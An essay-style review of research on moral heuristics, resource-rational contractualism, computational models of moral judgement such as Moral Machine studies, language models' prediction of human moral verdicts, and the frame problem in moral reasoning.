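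This assumption weakens the further proposal that ethical theories are different ways of allocating limited computation. On this account, utilitarians consider many people in moderate depth, while contractualists, who ask whether each person could reasonably object, consider a few people in great depth. Kanwal and colleagues describe these comparisons as schematic, and the comparisons may help explain why different theories seem attractive in different situations. But the theories also have different aims. Suppose one policy gives nine people a benefit of 10 each and a tenth person nothing, while another gives all ten people a benefit of 5. A utilitarian prefers the first policy because its total benefit is 90 rather than 50. A contractualist who goes by the worst-off person's objection, as in Kanwal and colleagues' model, prefers the second. Both can easily do the arithmetic, so more computing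 power wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

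## When do simple rules of thumb judge better than full calculation?

People usually defend heuristics because they save effort. Following the rule "keep your promises" is quicker than working out the consequences each time, though it leads to a few mistakes. In *Moral Satisficing* (2010), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a stronger claim, that a simple rule can give better results than a full calculation even when you have time to calculate. By "satisficing" he means deciding by heuristics, not settling for a worse outcome.

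The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more wary of heuristics, arguing in *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics* (2005) that they pervade moral thinking and cause moral errors that people with very different moral views can recognise.

### Shortcuts that misfire

Sunstein argues that moral heuristics are generalisations from familiar cases in which they work well, and that they lead to mistakes when people treat them as universal principles. "Punish betrayals of trust" is a sensible rule for dealing with a dishonest babysitter, but people also seem to apply it to airbags, which can cause the kind of harm they are meant to prevent.

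In a 2003 experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, participants chose between two cars. Drivers of car A had a 2 per cent chance of dying in a serious crash. Drivers of car B had a 1 per cent chance, plus a 0.01 per cent chance that the airbag itself would kill them. More than two-thirds chose car A, accepting nearly twice the risk of death. When the choice was between risks of 2 per cent and 1.01 per cent, and neither involved being killed by a safety device, people chose the smaller risk.

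This example is convincing because the participants presumably wanted to survive, so they were mistaken by their own standards. Sunstein's other examples are more disputed. He thinks people oppose emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute, because they apply the rule that nobody should be able to pay for permission to do wrong. He argues that the rule is right about assault, but that some pollution is a by-product of useful activity. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to such trading because it removes the stigma from polluting, and he could answer that this is a considered view, not a shortcut. Sunstein can call it a misfiring heuristic only if he has already decided that emissions trading is acceptable.

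### The organ-donation default

Gigerenzer's main example comes from a 2003 study by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. In Germany, where people had to sign up as organ donors, about 12 per cent were potential donors. In France and Austria, where everyone was a donor unless they opted out, the figure was 99.9 per cent. Gigerenzer thinks most people in all three countries followed the same heuristic: "If there is a default, do nothing about it."

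Johnson and Goldstein also asked Americans to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and could confirm or change their donor status. More than 80 per cent ended up as donors when that was the default, but only about half as many did when the default was not to donate. With no default, a large majority chose to donate. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the low numbers either, since the Netherlands sent 12 million letters about donation to a population of 16 million, with almost no effect.

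The default rule can be a poor guide even to what its users want. In a European survey, 69 per cent of Danes said they would donate an organ after death, but only about 4 per cent were potential donors. In Sweden, 81 per cent said they would donate and about 86 per cent were potential donors. If the survey was accurate, at least 65 per cent of Danes were willing but not registered, and at least 5 per cent of Swedes were potential donors who had not said they would donate.

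Gigerenzer concludes that changing the default for organ donation would do more than further appeals to conscience. In *Autonomy by Default*, Sunstein argues that if presumed consent wrongs people, it is because nobody should lose parts of their body without explicit consent, not because there is anything wrong with defaults in general. Someone who holds this view could think that taking one unwilling person's organs is a worse mistake than failing to use those of several willing people, and the donor figures can't show whether they are right.

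Changing the default also has a smaller effect on donations than on the number of potential donors. Gigerenzer cites an estimate that, after accounting for other influences, actual donation rates are on average 25 to 30 per cent higher in countries with presumed consent. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, also find higher rates of donation and transplantation in these countries, but describe presumed consent as one factor among many.

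### Why ignoring information can help

The donation figures show only that a heuristic's results depend on its surroundings. Gigerenzer uses an example from investment to argue that a heuristic can also do better than calculation. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method that uses past returns to find the best mix of investments, but he divided his own retirement money equally among his investments. Later studies found that equal division did better than Markowitz's method when the method had ten years of data. With 50 investments, the method would need about 500 years of data to outperform equal division.

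A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a charity is sending meals to a village that needs 110. One option is a rule of thumb, "send 100 to every village", which is always 10 short. The other is to send visitors and average their estimates. The estimates are right on average, but each has a standard deviation (roughly, a typical error) of 30. If the visitors judge independently, the average of *n* estimates has an expected squared error of 900/*n*:

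| Method | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Always send 100 | 100 |
| Average of 4 estimates | 225 |
| Average of 9 estimates | 100 |
| Average of 36 estimates | 25 |

In statistics, bias is a steady error and variance is the scatter from one sample to another. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. The rule of thumb has some bias but no variance, because it doesn't use the visitors' estimates. It does better than the average of those estimates when there are fewer than nine visitors. But if the village needed 200 meals, the rule's squared error would be 10,000, and even a single visitor's estimate would be a better guide. A heuristic therefore suits an environment only if its bias there is small compared with the errors that a small sample would introduce.

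The charity could also combine the two methods. With four visitors, giving the rule of thumb 70 per cent of the weight and the average estimate 30 per cent reduces the expected squared error to about 69, less than either method gives alone. So the example is an argument against trusting a small sample too much, rather than against calculation. Gigerenzer could reply that choosing good weights requires knowing roughly how far the rule is from the truth, which the charity may not know.

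He also draws on the economic theory of the second best, which holds that if you can't meet all the conditions for the best outcome, meeting more of the remaining ones may not bring you closer to it. He infers that maximising is not a sound standard when the facts are uncertain, but this goes too far. The theory shows that trying to maximise can backfire. A utilitarian can accept that, along with the limits on computation, and still judge methods by how much good they do.

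### Better by what measure?

An investor can measure success in money and the charity can count meals, but moral problems often have no agreed measure of success. Gigerenzer responds that his theory explains behaviour and helps people reach their goals, but doesn't determine what those goals should be. In *Moral intuition = fast and frugal heuristics?* (2008), he writes that heuristics "are not normative ideals".

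Once a goal is fixed, we can check whether a rule achieves it. Suppose parents want each child to receive the same amount of their time over the whole of childhood, and they divide each day equally among the children at home. Their children are born three years apart and leave at 18. With two children, each receives the equivalent of 10.5 years of the parents' full attention. With three, the eldest and youngest each receive 8.5 years and the middle child only 7, because the middle child never has the parents to itself. Dividing each day equally therefore achieves the parents' goal with two children but not with three.

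A heuristic can also serve a terrible goal. The rule "if a person is an authority, follow requests" coordinates people well, whether they are putting out a fire or hurting someone. Gigerenzer suggests that it was at work in Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give a learner electric shocks. In one version, 65 per cent of participants continued to the highest level, 450 volts.

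Sunstein looks for errors that nearly everyone would acknowledge on reflection, as with the airbags. He concedes in *Fast, Frugal, and (Sometimes) Wrong* (2008) that treating moral problems as arithmetic is contentious. His approach and Gigerenzer's both work when people share a goal, such as staying alive or treating their children equally. Neither helps much with emissions trading, where part of the dispute is about what the goal should be.

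### Rules as cheap agreements

Many utilitarians think that moral rules are shortcuts that approximate the greatest total benefit. *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) proposes that many of these rules instead approximate what the people affected would agree to if they could negotiate.

The two ideals can give different answers. Suppose Ann and Ben have to share ten tokens, each worth $1 to Ann and $2 to Ben. Giving Ben all ten produces the largest total, $20, but Ann has no reason to agree. The standard bargaining formula maximises the product of the two gains, so each person gets five tokens. Ann gains $5 and Ben gains $10. The total is only $15, but both are better off than without a deal.

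Real negotiation takes time, and sometimes the other person is out of reach. Levine and colleagues describe several cheaper substitutes:

- **Imagined bargaining:** you ask what the other person would say. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient because the patient would presumably consent.
- **Universalisation:** you ask what would happen if everyone felt free to act in the same way.
- **Calculating outcomes:** you add up the effects on each person, giving some people more weight than others. Past agreements help to set the weights, so a teacher gives great weight to his pupils' welfare at school but less during the holidays.
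- **Following a rule:** you wait your turn without considering either the consequences or what anyone would agree to.

Imagined bargaining leads to the right answer about the promise at the pond, because your friend would surely release you from it if you could phone. It also seems to predict some less obvious judgements. In one experiment, participants considered someone who could earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour was out of reach. Their judgements depended on whether the neighbour would get a large enough share of the money to have agreed. A model of imagined bargaining fitted these judgements better than models based on rules or total welfare.

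Levine and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover all of morality. A worker with no alternative may accept terrible pay and conditions. Many people think such an agreement is wrong, but it is acceptable under bargaining theory because it leaves both sides better off. The theory also doesn't explain why parents have duties to infants, who have no bargaining power. The drowning child is in a similar position, since she has little to offer a passing stranger.

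Levine and colleagues suggest that people may extend rules from ordinary bargains to such cases, or imagine an agreement between people who don't know their own place in society. John Rawls used the second idea in his theory of justice. Such an agreement would protect the worker and the child, but only by replacing a bargain between actual people with an imagined one that excludes unequal power from the start.

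The gaps matter more if the theory is meant to guide decisions, not just describe them. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose using it to make AI systems act on suitable values. An AI system guided by it would need some further reason to object to the worker's pay. Lieder, Cheung and Maier, in *What is Morality for?*, compare the theory with two rival standards, expected choiceworthiness and global consequentialism. Global consequentialism judges everything, including rules and habits of thought, by its consequences. Contractualism provides a measure of how well a heuristic works, but people who reject the contractualist ideal will also reject that measure.

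### When people accept queue-jumping

Queues are a good test because the rule is simple and everyone knows some exceptions. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read short stories about a queue in one of three places: a deli (12 stories), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). In one story, a customer eating soup has dropped his spoon and wants another. In others, a diabetic urgently needs sugar, or a traveller's flight leaves in three hours.

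Participants answered yes or no to whether the person could skip the queue. They also rated how skipping would affect that person, people at various points in the queue, and everyone in the queue combined. Finally, they judged how much better or worse off people would be if everyone in that situation skipped the queue.

The share of participants who accepted queue-jumping varied by degrees from story to story. The rule "you may skip if you don't want the main service", which would allow someone to fetch a spoon but not to order a sandwich, couldn't account for this pattern. The verdicts correlated most strongly with the answer to "what if everyone did this?" The benefit to the person skipping seemed to make no difference.

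Awad and colleagues conclude that people weren't using a simple rule, but the group results don't establish this because each participant answered only yes or no. If 60 per cent follow one simple rule and 40 per cent follow another, the group will look divided even though nobody is weighing anything.

The correlation also doesn't show whether people disapproved because they expected bad results or predicted bad results because they already disapproved. Half the participants gave their ratings before their verdicts and half afterwards, and the order made no detectable difference. Awad and colleagues suggest that people had thought about the consequences before they judged. But the order might also make no difference if people judged first and chose ratings to match.

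To represent these judgements, Awad and colleagues adapted a conditional preference network, or CP-net. A CP-net stores preferences that depend on other choices, such as "I prefer red wine to white if the meal includes meat". It has no separate place for facts that nobody in the situation chooses, such as whether the queue is at an airport, or for estimates of what would happen. The new version, called a SEP-net, has three layers:

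1. **Scenario variables** describe the situation, such as the place and the reason for skipping.
2. **Evaluation variables** contain estimates, such as how much worse off the last person would be.
3. **Preference variables** contain the verdict, here whether skipping the queue is acceptable.

A direct link from the scenario to the verdict represents quick judgement, as when a man refuses to let anyone ahead of him at an airport, whatever the reason. A link that passes through the evaluations represents reflective judgement.

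In the study, verdicts about the airport differed from those about the deli and the bathroom, so Awad and colleagues added a direct link from place to verdict. The link shows that place mattered, but it doesn't show that people judged quickly. People might have thought carefully about security or missed flights, which none of the ratings measured separately. A SEP-net gives a single verdict for each combination of facts and estimates, so representing a divided group would require a separate network for each person or added probabilities. Although the network has a quick route and a reflective one, it doesn't specify when a person should switch between them.

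### Knowing when to leave a rule

Levine and colleagues predict that people will reconsider a rule when the situation is unusual, when the stakes are high, or when they expect to gain from a new arrangement. Expecting to gain may be a good predictor of when people reconsider a rule, but it is a poor reason to do so. An employee who would lose a better office under a seniority rule has a motive to find fault with it, even if it is fair. Sunstein concedes that simple principles may lead to fewer mistakes than case-by-case assessment, partly because people's own interests are so often involved.

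The purpose of the rule is a better guide. Levine and colleagues compare a customer who got the wrong coffee with one who is in a hurry. Both would benefit from going to the front, but the queue exists to share the waiting fairly, and only the customer who got the wrong coffee has already waited.

Someone could also weigh the benefits of thinking further against its downsides. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the rule is wrong in this case, the mistake would do 100 units of harm, and reflection would certainly prevent it. Reflection then prevents 5 units of expected harm, so it makes sense only if its downsides amount to less than that. High stakes make reflection more valuable, but they can also make delay more dangerous. At the pond, every second of thought increases the risk that the child will drown, so a bystander should immediately follow the rule about saving lives.

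This comparison leads to a regress, because estimating the 5 per cent takes thought, and you would have to decide whether that thought was worth the effort, and so on. The regress stops only if something other than a calculation prompts you to reconsider. Gigerenzer's account allows for this. People learn which heuristics have worked before, and features of the situation, such as how much time they have or whether there is anyone to imitate, trigger one or another, often unconsciously. An observer could describe this process as another rule, but the person doesn't have to consult it.

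The process may not be efficient, however. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which process people use, because people prefer some kinds of judgement to others and decisions that reuse old answers tend to persist. If so, people may keep to a rule even when they could easily think again. In their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine and colleagues welcome the commentaries for clarifying the limits of their theory and use them to revise it.

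People also need feedback to learn when to stop using a rule. An investor who chooses badly will see the losses, but a Dane who would like to be an organ donor and never registers will probably never find out that doing nothing was a mistake.

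## How well do models predict people's moral judgements?

One measure of a descriptive model of moral judgement is how often it predicts people's answers to new cases. The largest collection of answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. It gathered about forty million choices from more than 200 countries.

In every case, the car can stay in its lane or swerve, and either way it kills someone. The groups at risk are drawn from twenty types of character, such as a girl, an old man, a female doctor, a criminal or a dog. Pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally.

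### Estimating a person's values from eight answers

A session on the website has only 13 cases, too few to work out separately how much a visitor values each character. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, reduce the problem by describing the characters and their circumstances with 18 shared features, such as "female", "old" and "doctor". Each visitor has a weight for each feature, and the value of an outcome is the sum of the weights that apply to everyone it saves. The model turns these values into a probability:

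P(swerve) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U))

Here U is the value of swerving minus the value of staying. Suppose swerving saves a girl and staying saves an old man. If, for one visitor, the girl's features add up to 1.5 and the old man's to 0.5, then U is 1, and the model gives a 73 per cent chance that this visitor swerves. If swerving and staying were worth the same, the chance would be 50 per cent.

Kim and colleagues also assume that people's weights scatter around the average for their group, such as a country, which makes the model hierarchical. The estimate for each visitor starts at the group average, and each answer moves it towards that visitor's own values. The model also estimates which weights are correlated. If people who place a high value on infants tend to do the same for pregnant women, a visitor's choice about an infant is evidence about both weights.

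Kim and colleagues tested the model by fitting it to each visitor's first eight answers and predicting the other five. It predicted these better than simpler versions without the group average, the individual weights or the shared features. A version that treated every visitor separately didn't improve as the sample grew, because it didn't use one visitor's answers to predict another's.

Visitors also took longer to decide cases where the model put the chance of swerving near 50 per cent. Kim and colleagues count this as evidence that the model represents how people resolve dilemmas. The evidence is weak because any model that can identify close cases would predict slower answers to them, whether or not people add up weights.

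### Twenty-two numbers against three thousand

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car threatens two groups of pedestrians. Their compact model has 22 parameters (numbers adjusted to fit the data): a value for each of the 20 characters, a penalty for making the car swerve, and a penalty for crossing illegally. They compared it with a neural network that received the same information but had over 3,000 parameters and made no assumptions about how to combine that information.

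The compact model predicted new answers better than the network when samples were small, but worse when they were large. People's choices must therefore have contained patterns that the compact model's 22 numbers did not capture.

The compact model's worst predictions are the obvious place to look for them, but these can be misleading. In the dilemma it predicted worst, 99.4 per cent of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans rather than a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26 per cent of people chose to kill the humans. Agrawal and colleagues treat the result as noise, but an error in the data seems more likely, since 649 people answering independently could hardly produce it by chance.

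Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked for cases where the compact model disagreed with the network rather than with the data. In many of these, a human was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. The compact model added the penalty for swerving to the penalty for crossing illegally, and the total outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. It therefore predicted that most people would choose to kill the human, but most chose to swerve. The researchers added a principle that favours humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals, along with five similar contrasts, such as young against old. In later rounds they added more contrasts and combinations of them.

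| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The two penalties only | 63.0% |
| Character values only | 71.9% |
| Both (22 parameters) | 75.6% |
| With six contrasts | 76.0% |
| With further contrasts | 76.4% |
| With combinations of two features | 76.4% |
| With combinations of three features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is a rough ceiling for models without information about who is answering. People disagree about the same dilemma, so such a model can't do better than give the most common answer. The true ceiling is probably a little lower, because the most common answers were identified from the same data used to score them. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the model with 22 parameters achieves 25.6 of the 30.4 percentage points available above chance. A model with separate weights for each person, like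 that of Kim and colleagues, could in principle exceed the ceiling.

Patterns found by searching a large dataset can arise by chance, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of them in new experiments, registering their predictions in advance. When people chose between saving a human and saving a dog, they saved the human 11 to 28 per cent less often if the human was a criminal.

The next experiment concerned children who cross illegally. In some dilemmas, participants chose between a child and an old person, and in others an adult stood beside each of them. Adding the same adult to both sides shouldn't matter if people simply add up the values of the people on each side. But when the child's side was crossing illegally, participants were less willing to save that side if an adult was there too, perhaps because they excuse a child who doesn't know better. Three of the four predicted differences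 were statistically significant.

In the third experiment, participants chose whether to save a man or a woman, or a large person or an athlete. When there was no crossing signal and the car was heading for the woman or the athlete, participants' willingness to save that person was halfway between the levels for legal and illegal crossing. When it was heading for the man or the large person instead, participants treated that person almost as if he or she were crossing illegally. All the predictions for this experiment held.

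These results are good evidence that a short list of weights can reproduce most of what is predictable in a large set of verdicts. They fit the argument that people who learn moral words from examples must be following some pattern, although that argument was about what is right, not what people choose. The results are weaker evidence of how people reach their verdicts, because a penalty for swerving predicts the same choices whether people object to intervening or just prefer to leave things as they are.

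These results also cannot show that a compact model would work outside the Moral Machine's template. The website's designers picked the characters and deliberately varied all six of the contrasts that Agrawal and colleagues added first, so the relevant features were already in the data. No one in these dilemmas has made a promise or given consent, and every outcome is certain. Even in stories about jumping a queue, which involve a single rule, people's judgements depend on facts that the Moral Machine's dilemmas cannot include, such as whether someone has dropped a spoon.

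### Stories instead of a template

*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) describes COMETH, a system that starts from 300 short written scenarios about six kinds of act, including euthanasia, stealing and lying out of self-interest. The researchers divided 101 participants into six groups, and each group judged 50 scenarios by choosing blame, support or neutral, so about 17 people judged each scenario. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. The published proportions match ten people supporting the farmer, four choosing neutral and three blaming him.

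COMETH makes its predictions in stages:

1. A language model picks out the act, such as shooting a stranger.
2. COMETH groups scenarios about the same act that drew similar spreads of answers.
3. A language model lists features that set each group apart, and COMETH learns how strongly each feature points to each group.
4. For a new scenario, COMETH finds the group that its features fit best and predicts that group's most common answer.

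The features are in plain words, so a reader can check them. In the farmer's case, COMETH marks "armed attacker" as present, although the scenario doesn't describe the stranger as armed or attacking anyone. Perhaps the farmer's gun led the language model to mark this feature.

COMETH matched the majority's answer about 60 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent when Morlat and colleagues asked the same language models for a verdict directly. This comparison overstates COMETH's advantage. With three possible answers, guessing would be right about a third of the time, so the directly prompted models did no better than chance. Two of the three models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the third had 80 billion. One of the small models scored between 41 and 64 per cent depending on the prompt. COMETH also had the advantage of learning from the participants' own answers. The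 result supports adding structure and human data to a weak language model, but it is weak evidence of what stronger models can do.

### Language models as predictors

In 2021, Jiang and colleagues introduced Delphi, a language model trained specifically to give moral verdicts. They trained it on 1.75 million human judgements, which according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) came mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. Delphi could adjust its verdicts to subtle changes of context, but it inherited the biases of its training data. Jiang and colleagues recommended combining such models with explicit moral theories.

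General-purpose language models now predict average ratings very closely without training of this kind. A 2023 study by Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 for GPT-5.4 on a small set of items.

A high correlation is easier to reach when the items range from plainly kind to plainly cruel, and it can hide mistakes about particular cases. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of the 464 scenarios and changed a few words, or even a single letter, so that the meaning changed. In one, someone cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which became "to shave him". On a scale where negative numbers mean wrong, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely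 moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. When an elderly neighbour shut out of a lift became an elderly mosquito, people's rating rose by more than three points and the model's by about 0.2. A test made up of familiar scenarios couldn't have revealed this problem. GPT-4o-mini is a small, older model, and newer ones may well do better.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared verdicts and reasons on 500 items covering everyday wrongs, excuses for neglecting a duty, fairness, welfare and character. Three people judged each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched their majority verdict on 88 to 89 per cent of items, and pairs of human judges agreed 88 per cent of the time.

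The two figures are similar but measure different things. If pairs of judges agree on 88 per cent of two-way verdicts, each judge must match the majority of three about 94 per cent of the time, partly because the judge's own vote counts towards the majority. So the models fell slightly short of the human level on this measure.

For some items, the judges and the models also explained a verdict of "wrong" by ticking principles, such as harm, honesty or keeping promises, on a list adapted from Ross's duties. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both parties ticked by the number at least one of them ticked. If one ticks harm and honesty and the other ticks harm and justice, the overlap is one third. On everyday wrongs, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two of the three leading models.

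Machidon and colleagues conclude that agreement on verdicts between models and people can conceal different moral grounds. The models' reasons did differ from people's, but people shared fewer than half of their reasons with one another, so a model differs from a person only slightly more than another person would. The models' similarity to each other is more striking than their difference from people. The principles a model selects are its stated reasons, which may not be what produced its verdict, and the same is true of people.

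### Predicting a divided public

Majority verdicts don't show how divided people are. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 versions of language models on Moral Machine cases and measured how far their preferences on nine factors, such as age and species, were from the human average. A model with ten times as many parameters was about 21 per cent closer, and size explained about half of the variation. But *Agentic Large Language Models* describes earlier work in which large models had nearly fixed preferences where people had graded ones. If 60 per cent of people would save the younger person, a model that always does so predicts the majority's choice but not that of the other 40 per cent.

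In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem using 1,618 real dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For each dilemma, they compared the share of commenters who judged the behaviour acceptable with how often a model did when asked repeatedly. The models' verdicts matched the commenters' when nearly all commenters agreed, but when commenters were evenly split, the best individual models were off by about 34 percentage points on average, usually because they gave the same verdict almost every time. The models' ten most common values accounted for 82 per cent of their mentions of values, compared with 35 per cent for people's ten most common values.

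Russo and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and mostly asked them for their own verdicts. Giving the same considered verdict every time doesn't mean a model has failed to predict the range of people's judgements. To test prediction directly, the researchers could have asked each model what share of people would approve. Their result matters most for users who take one model's verdict as a sign of what people in general think.

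The models' own verdicts are also least stable in borderline cases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that superficial edits to a dilemma had little effect, but that telling it from another person's point of view or asking for the explanation before the verdict changed whom the models blamed.

### What people say they do

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) studied how people reach a moral decision. They interviewed 20 members of the American public about which of two patients should receive a kidney.

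Researchers often fit such choices with a linear model, which multiplies each fact about a patient by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Half of the participants described something a linear model can't represent, such as a threshold. One thought it mattered whether a patient had children but not how many, because losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. In a linear model, going from one child to two counts as much as going from none to one, so the model can't capture this participant's concern for parents without adding a concern for larger families.

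Other participants gave a fact more or less weight depending on the rest of the case. Some cared about a patient's children only if the children were young. Several ignored differences that seemed small, then decided based on the most important remaining fact. Four changed their minds about which facts were relevant while explaining their reasons, and six were unsure of their decisions.

People can be wrong about how they reason, so these interviews don't prove that linear models misrepresent the process. But people's accounts do have some independent support. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) built models from thresholds and other heuristics that people had reported, and these models predicted individuals' choices about kidney allocation with high accuracy.

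### When the same person answers differently

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked the same people to choose between the same pairs of kidney patients, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, with 52 participants, people departed from their usual answer at most 1 per cent of the time when the choice was easy and 12 to 14 per cent of the time when it was controversial. If a person gives one answer to a choice 86 per cent of the time, a model that always predicts the same answer for that person can be right at most 86 per cent of the time.

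Carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause, since people took longer over the unusual answers than over their usual ones. Participants changed their answers most often when the two patients scored nearly the same under their own weights.

It is harder to tell whether people changed their whole way of deciding. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate linear model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 83 per cent of pairs. But when the researchers simulated participants who followed one fixed set of rules throughout, the models still agreed on only 89 per cent. More than half of the apparent change could therefore be error from fitting each model to just 60 answers.

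*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a later study with 404 participants, found that people changed between 6 and 20 per cent of their answers to repeated questions. Some participants seemed to simplify their approach over time by considering fewer facts, while others varied without any clear direction. The models predicted the less stable participants less accurately. Keswani and colleagues ask which answer an AI system should follow when a person has given two different ones. Presumably it should follow the later answer if the person had thought of a better reason, but the earlier one may be better if the person was just tired. A record of choices alone doesn't show whether the person reconsidered or was tired.

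### Right about people, wrong about the case

The Moral Machine experiments show that a more accurate model of people's moral judgements can be morally worse. At a crossing without a signal, people gave an athlete, but not a large person, the benefit of the doubt. Including this pattern makes a model predict people's judgements better. But few people would defend it as a reason to let someone die, and a car that followed the more accurate model would make morally worse decisions.

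Awad, Levine and colleagues similarly argue in *Computational ethics* that an algorithm analysing doctors' past decisions about scarce hospital beds might uncover factors that no official policy mentions. The algorithm couldn't determine whether these were sound criteria or unfounded biases, so ethicists and clinicians would have to decide, with input from the public.

Researchers can also test whether a model identifies the morally relevant points in a case, instead of counting how often its verdicts match people's. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis should cover. Earlier tests had scored language models' essays against these lists, with disappointing results. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write their own lists. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models contained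 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points, while the same models' essays had scored only 68 to 72 per cent. The models' lists also included many relevant points that the philosophers had left out.

This is good evidence that language models can identify moral considerations, and the standard is higher than agreement with a crowd. But a longer list is more likely to include any given point. A model with only 3 billion parameters also scored 81 per cent, although its essays scored 54. Zhu and Lazar regard weighing considerations as a more advanced ability than finding them.

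## Can a model allow for factors nobody has considered?

When philosophers list the points that matter in a dilemma, they can include only those that occur to them. Anyone deciding what to do has the same limitation, and can miss a relevant fact in two ways. You can fail to think of something you know, as when you are at the pond and don't remember the rope in your car. Or you can be unaware of the fact altogether, as when you jump in without ever having heard that very cold water can leave even a strong swimmer gasping and helpless. This unawareness differs from being unsure how likely the danger is, because you have no idea that it exists.

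### Finding what matters without checking everything

Computer scientists met the problem of finding relevant facts in the 1960s, when they tried to describe a changing world in logic. They wrote statements about what each act changes. In the examples in Lormand's *Frame Problem* (1998), pressing a switch changes whether a lamp is lit, and selling the lamp changes who owns it. A program that relies on ordinary deduction also needs statements about what stays the same, such as that pressing the switch doesn't change the owner. With 100 kinds of act and 1,000 facts, it might need nearly 100,000 of these extra statements. A default rule that facts stay as they are unless something changes them makes most of them unnecessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, researchers have more or less solved this technical version of the problem.

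Philosophers also use the term "frame problem" for a broader problem. Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs the robot should reconsider when it acts. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can respond to what is relevant when relevance depends on context.

Checking every belief would take too long. Suppose you have 10,000 beliefs and can check 1,000 of them per second for relevance to the drowning child. That takes ten seconds, but some facts matter only in combination. Knowing that the park keeper owns a ladder helps only if you also know where the keeper's hut is. You have about 50 million pairs of beliefs, and checking them all would take nearly 14 hours. You could mark some beliefs in advance as relevant to drowning, but almost any belief might matter in some situation. Fodor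 called this difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking" (quoted in Sperber and Wilson, 1996, *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*).

Moral rules might narrow the search. The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman thinks that people notice what matters using "rules of moral salience", which pick out features such as lying and stealing. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, objects that no finite list could include every feature that might matter, such as shoelace colour, an example Little also uses. A rule about promises covers the colour if you have promised to wear it, but Tsu adds that someone sincerely committed to keeping promises might still overlook it after a long day's work. So even if a code covered every case, people could fail to notice when it applies.

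### From the frame problem to moral principles

Horgan and Timmons (2009), in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, argue that the frame problem supports two claims. One is that exceptionless general principles don't fully systematise morality, and the other is that people can master morality without such a system. Their reasoning is roughly:

1. People take account of a great deal of background information when they make moral judgements, without going through it item by item.
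2. A mind that only applied program-like rules to explicit representations of facts couldn't do this.
3. So moral competence doesn't consist in applying exceptionless rules to such representations.
4. People could therefore master morality even if no exceptionless principles systematised it, which makes it more plausible that none do.

In *Illuminating Reasons*, a plan for a later book, Horgan and Timmons support the first step by comparing moral judgement to getting a joke. You laugh at once, although the joke depends on many facts that you don't consciously think of. In their moral example, a professor called Nicholas is leaving to finish an overdue article when he sees Tom, a struggling student, on the day before Tom's logic exam. Nicholas turns back to help almost immediately. He knows that Tom needs a C to graduate and has a job waiting, and that the editors could cope with another short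 delay. He doesn't go through these facts in his head, but could give them as reasons if someone asked.

Nicholas's ability to answer questions afterwards doesn't show that the facts influenced his decision, since he might recall them only when asked. A better test would be to change the facts. If Nicholas would have kept walking had Tom already been sure to pass, then Tom's need for a C presumably influenced his decision. People adjust their judgements in response to many such changes, so the first step is plausible, even if nobody takes account of everything.

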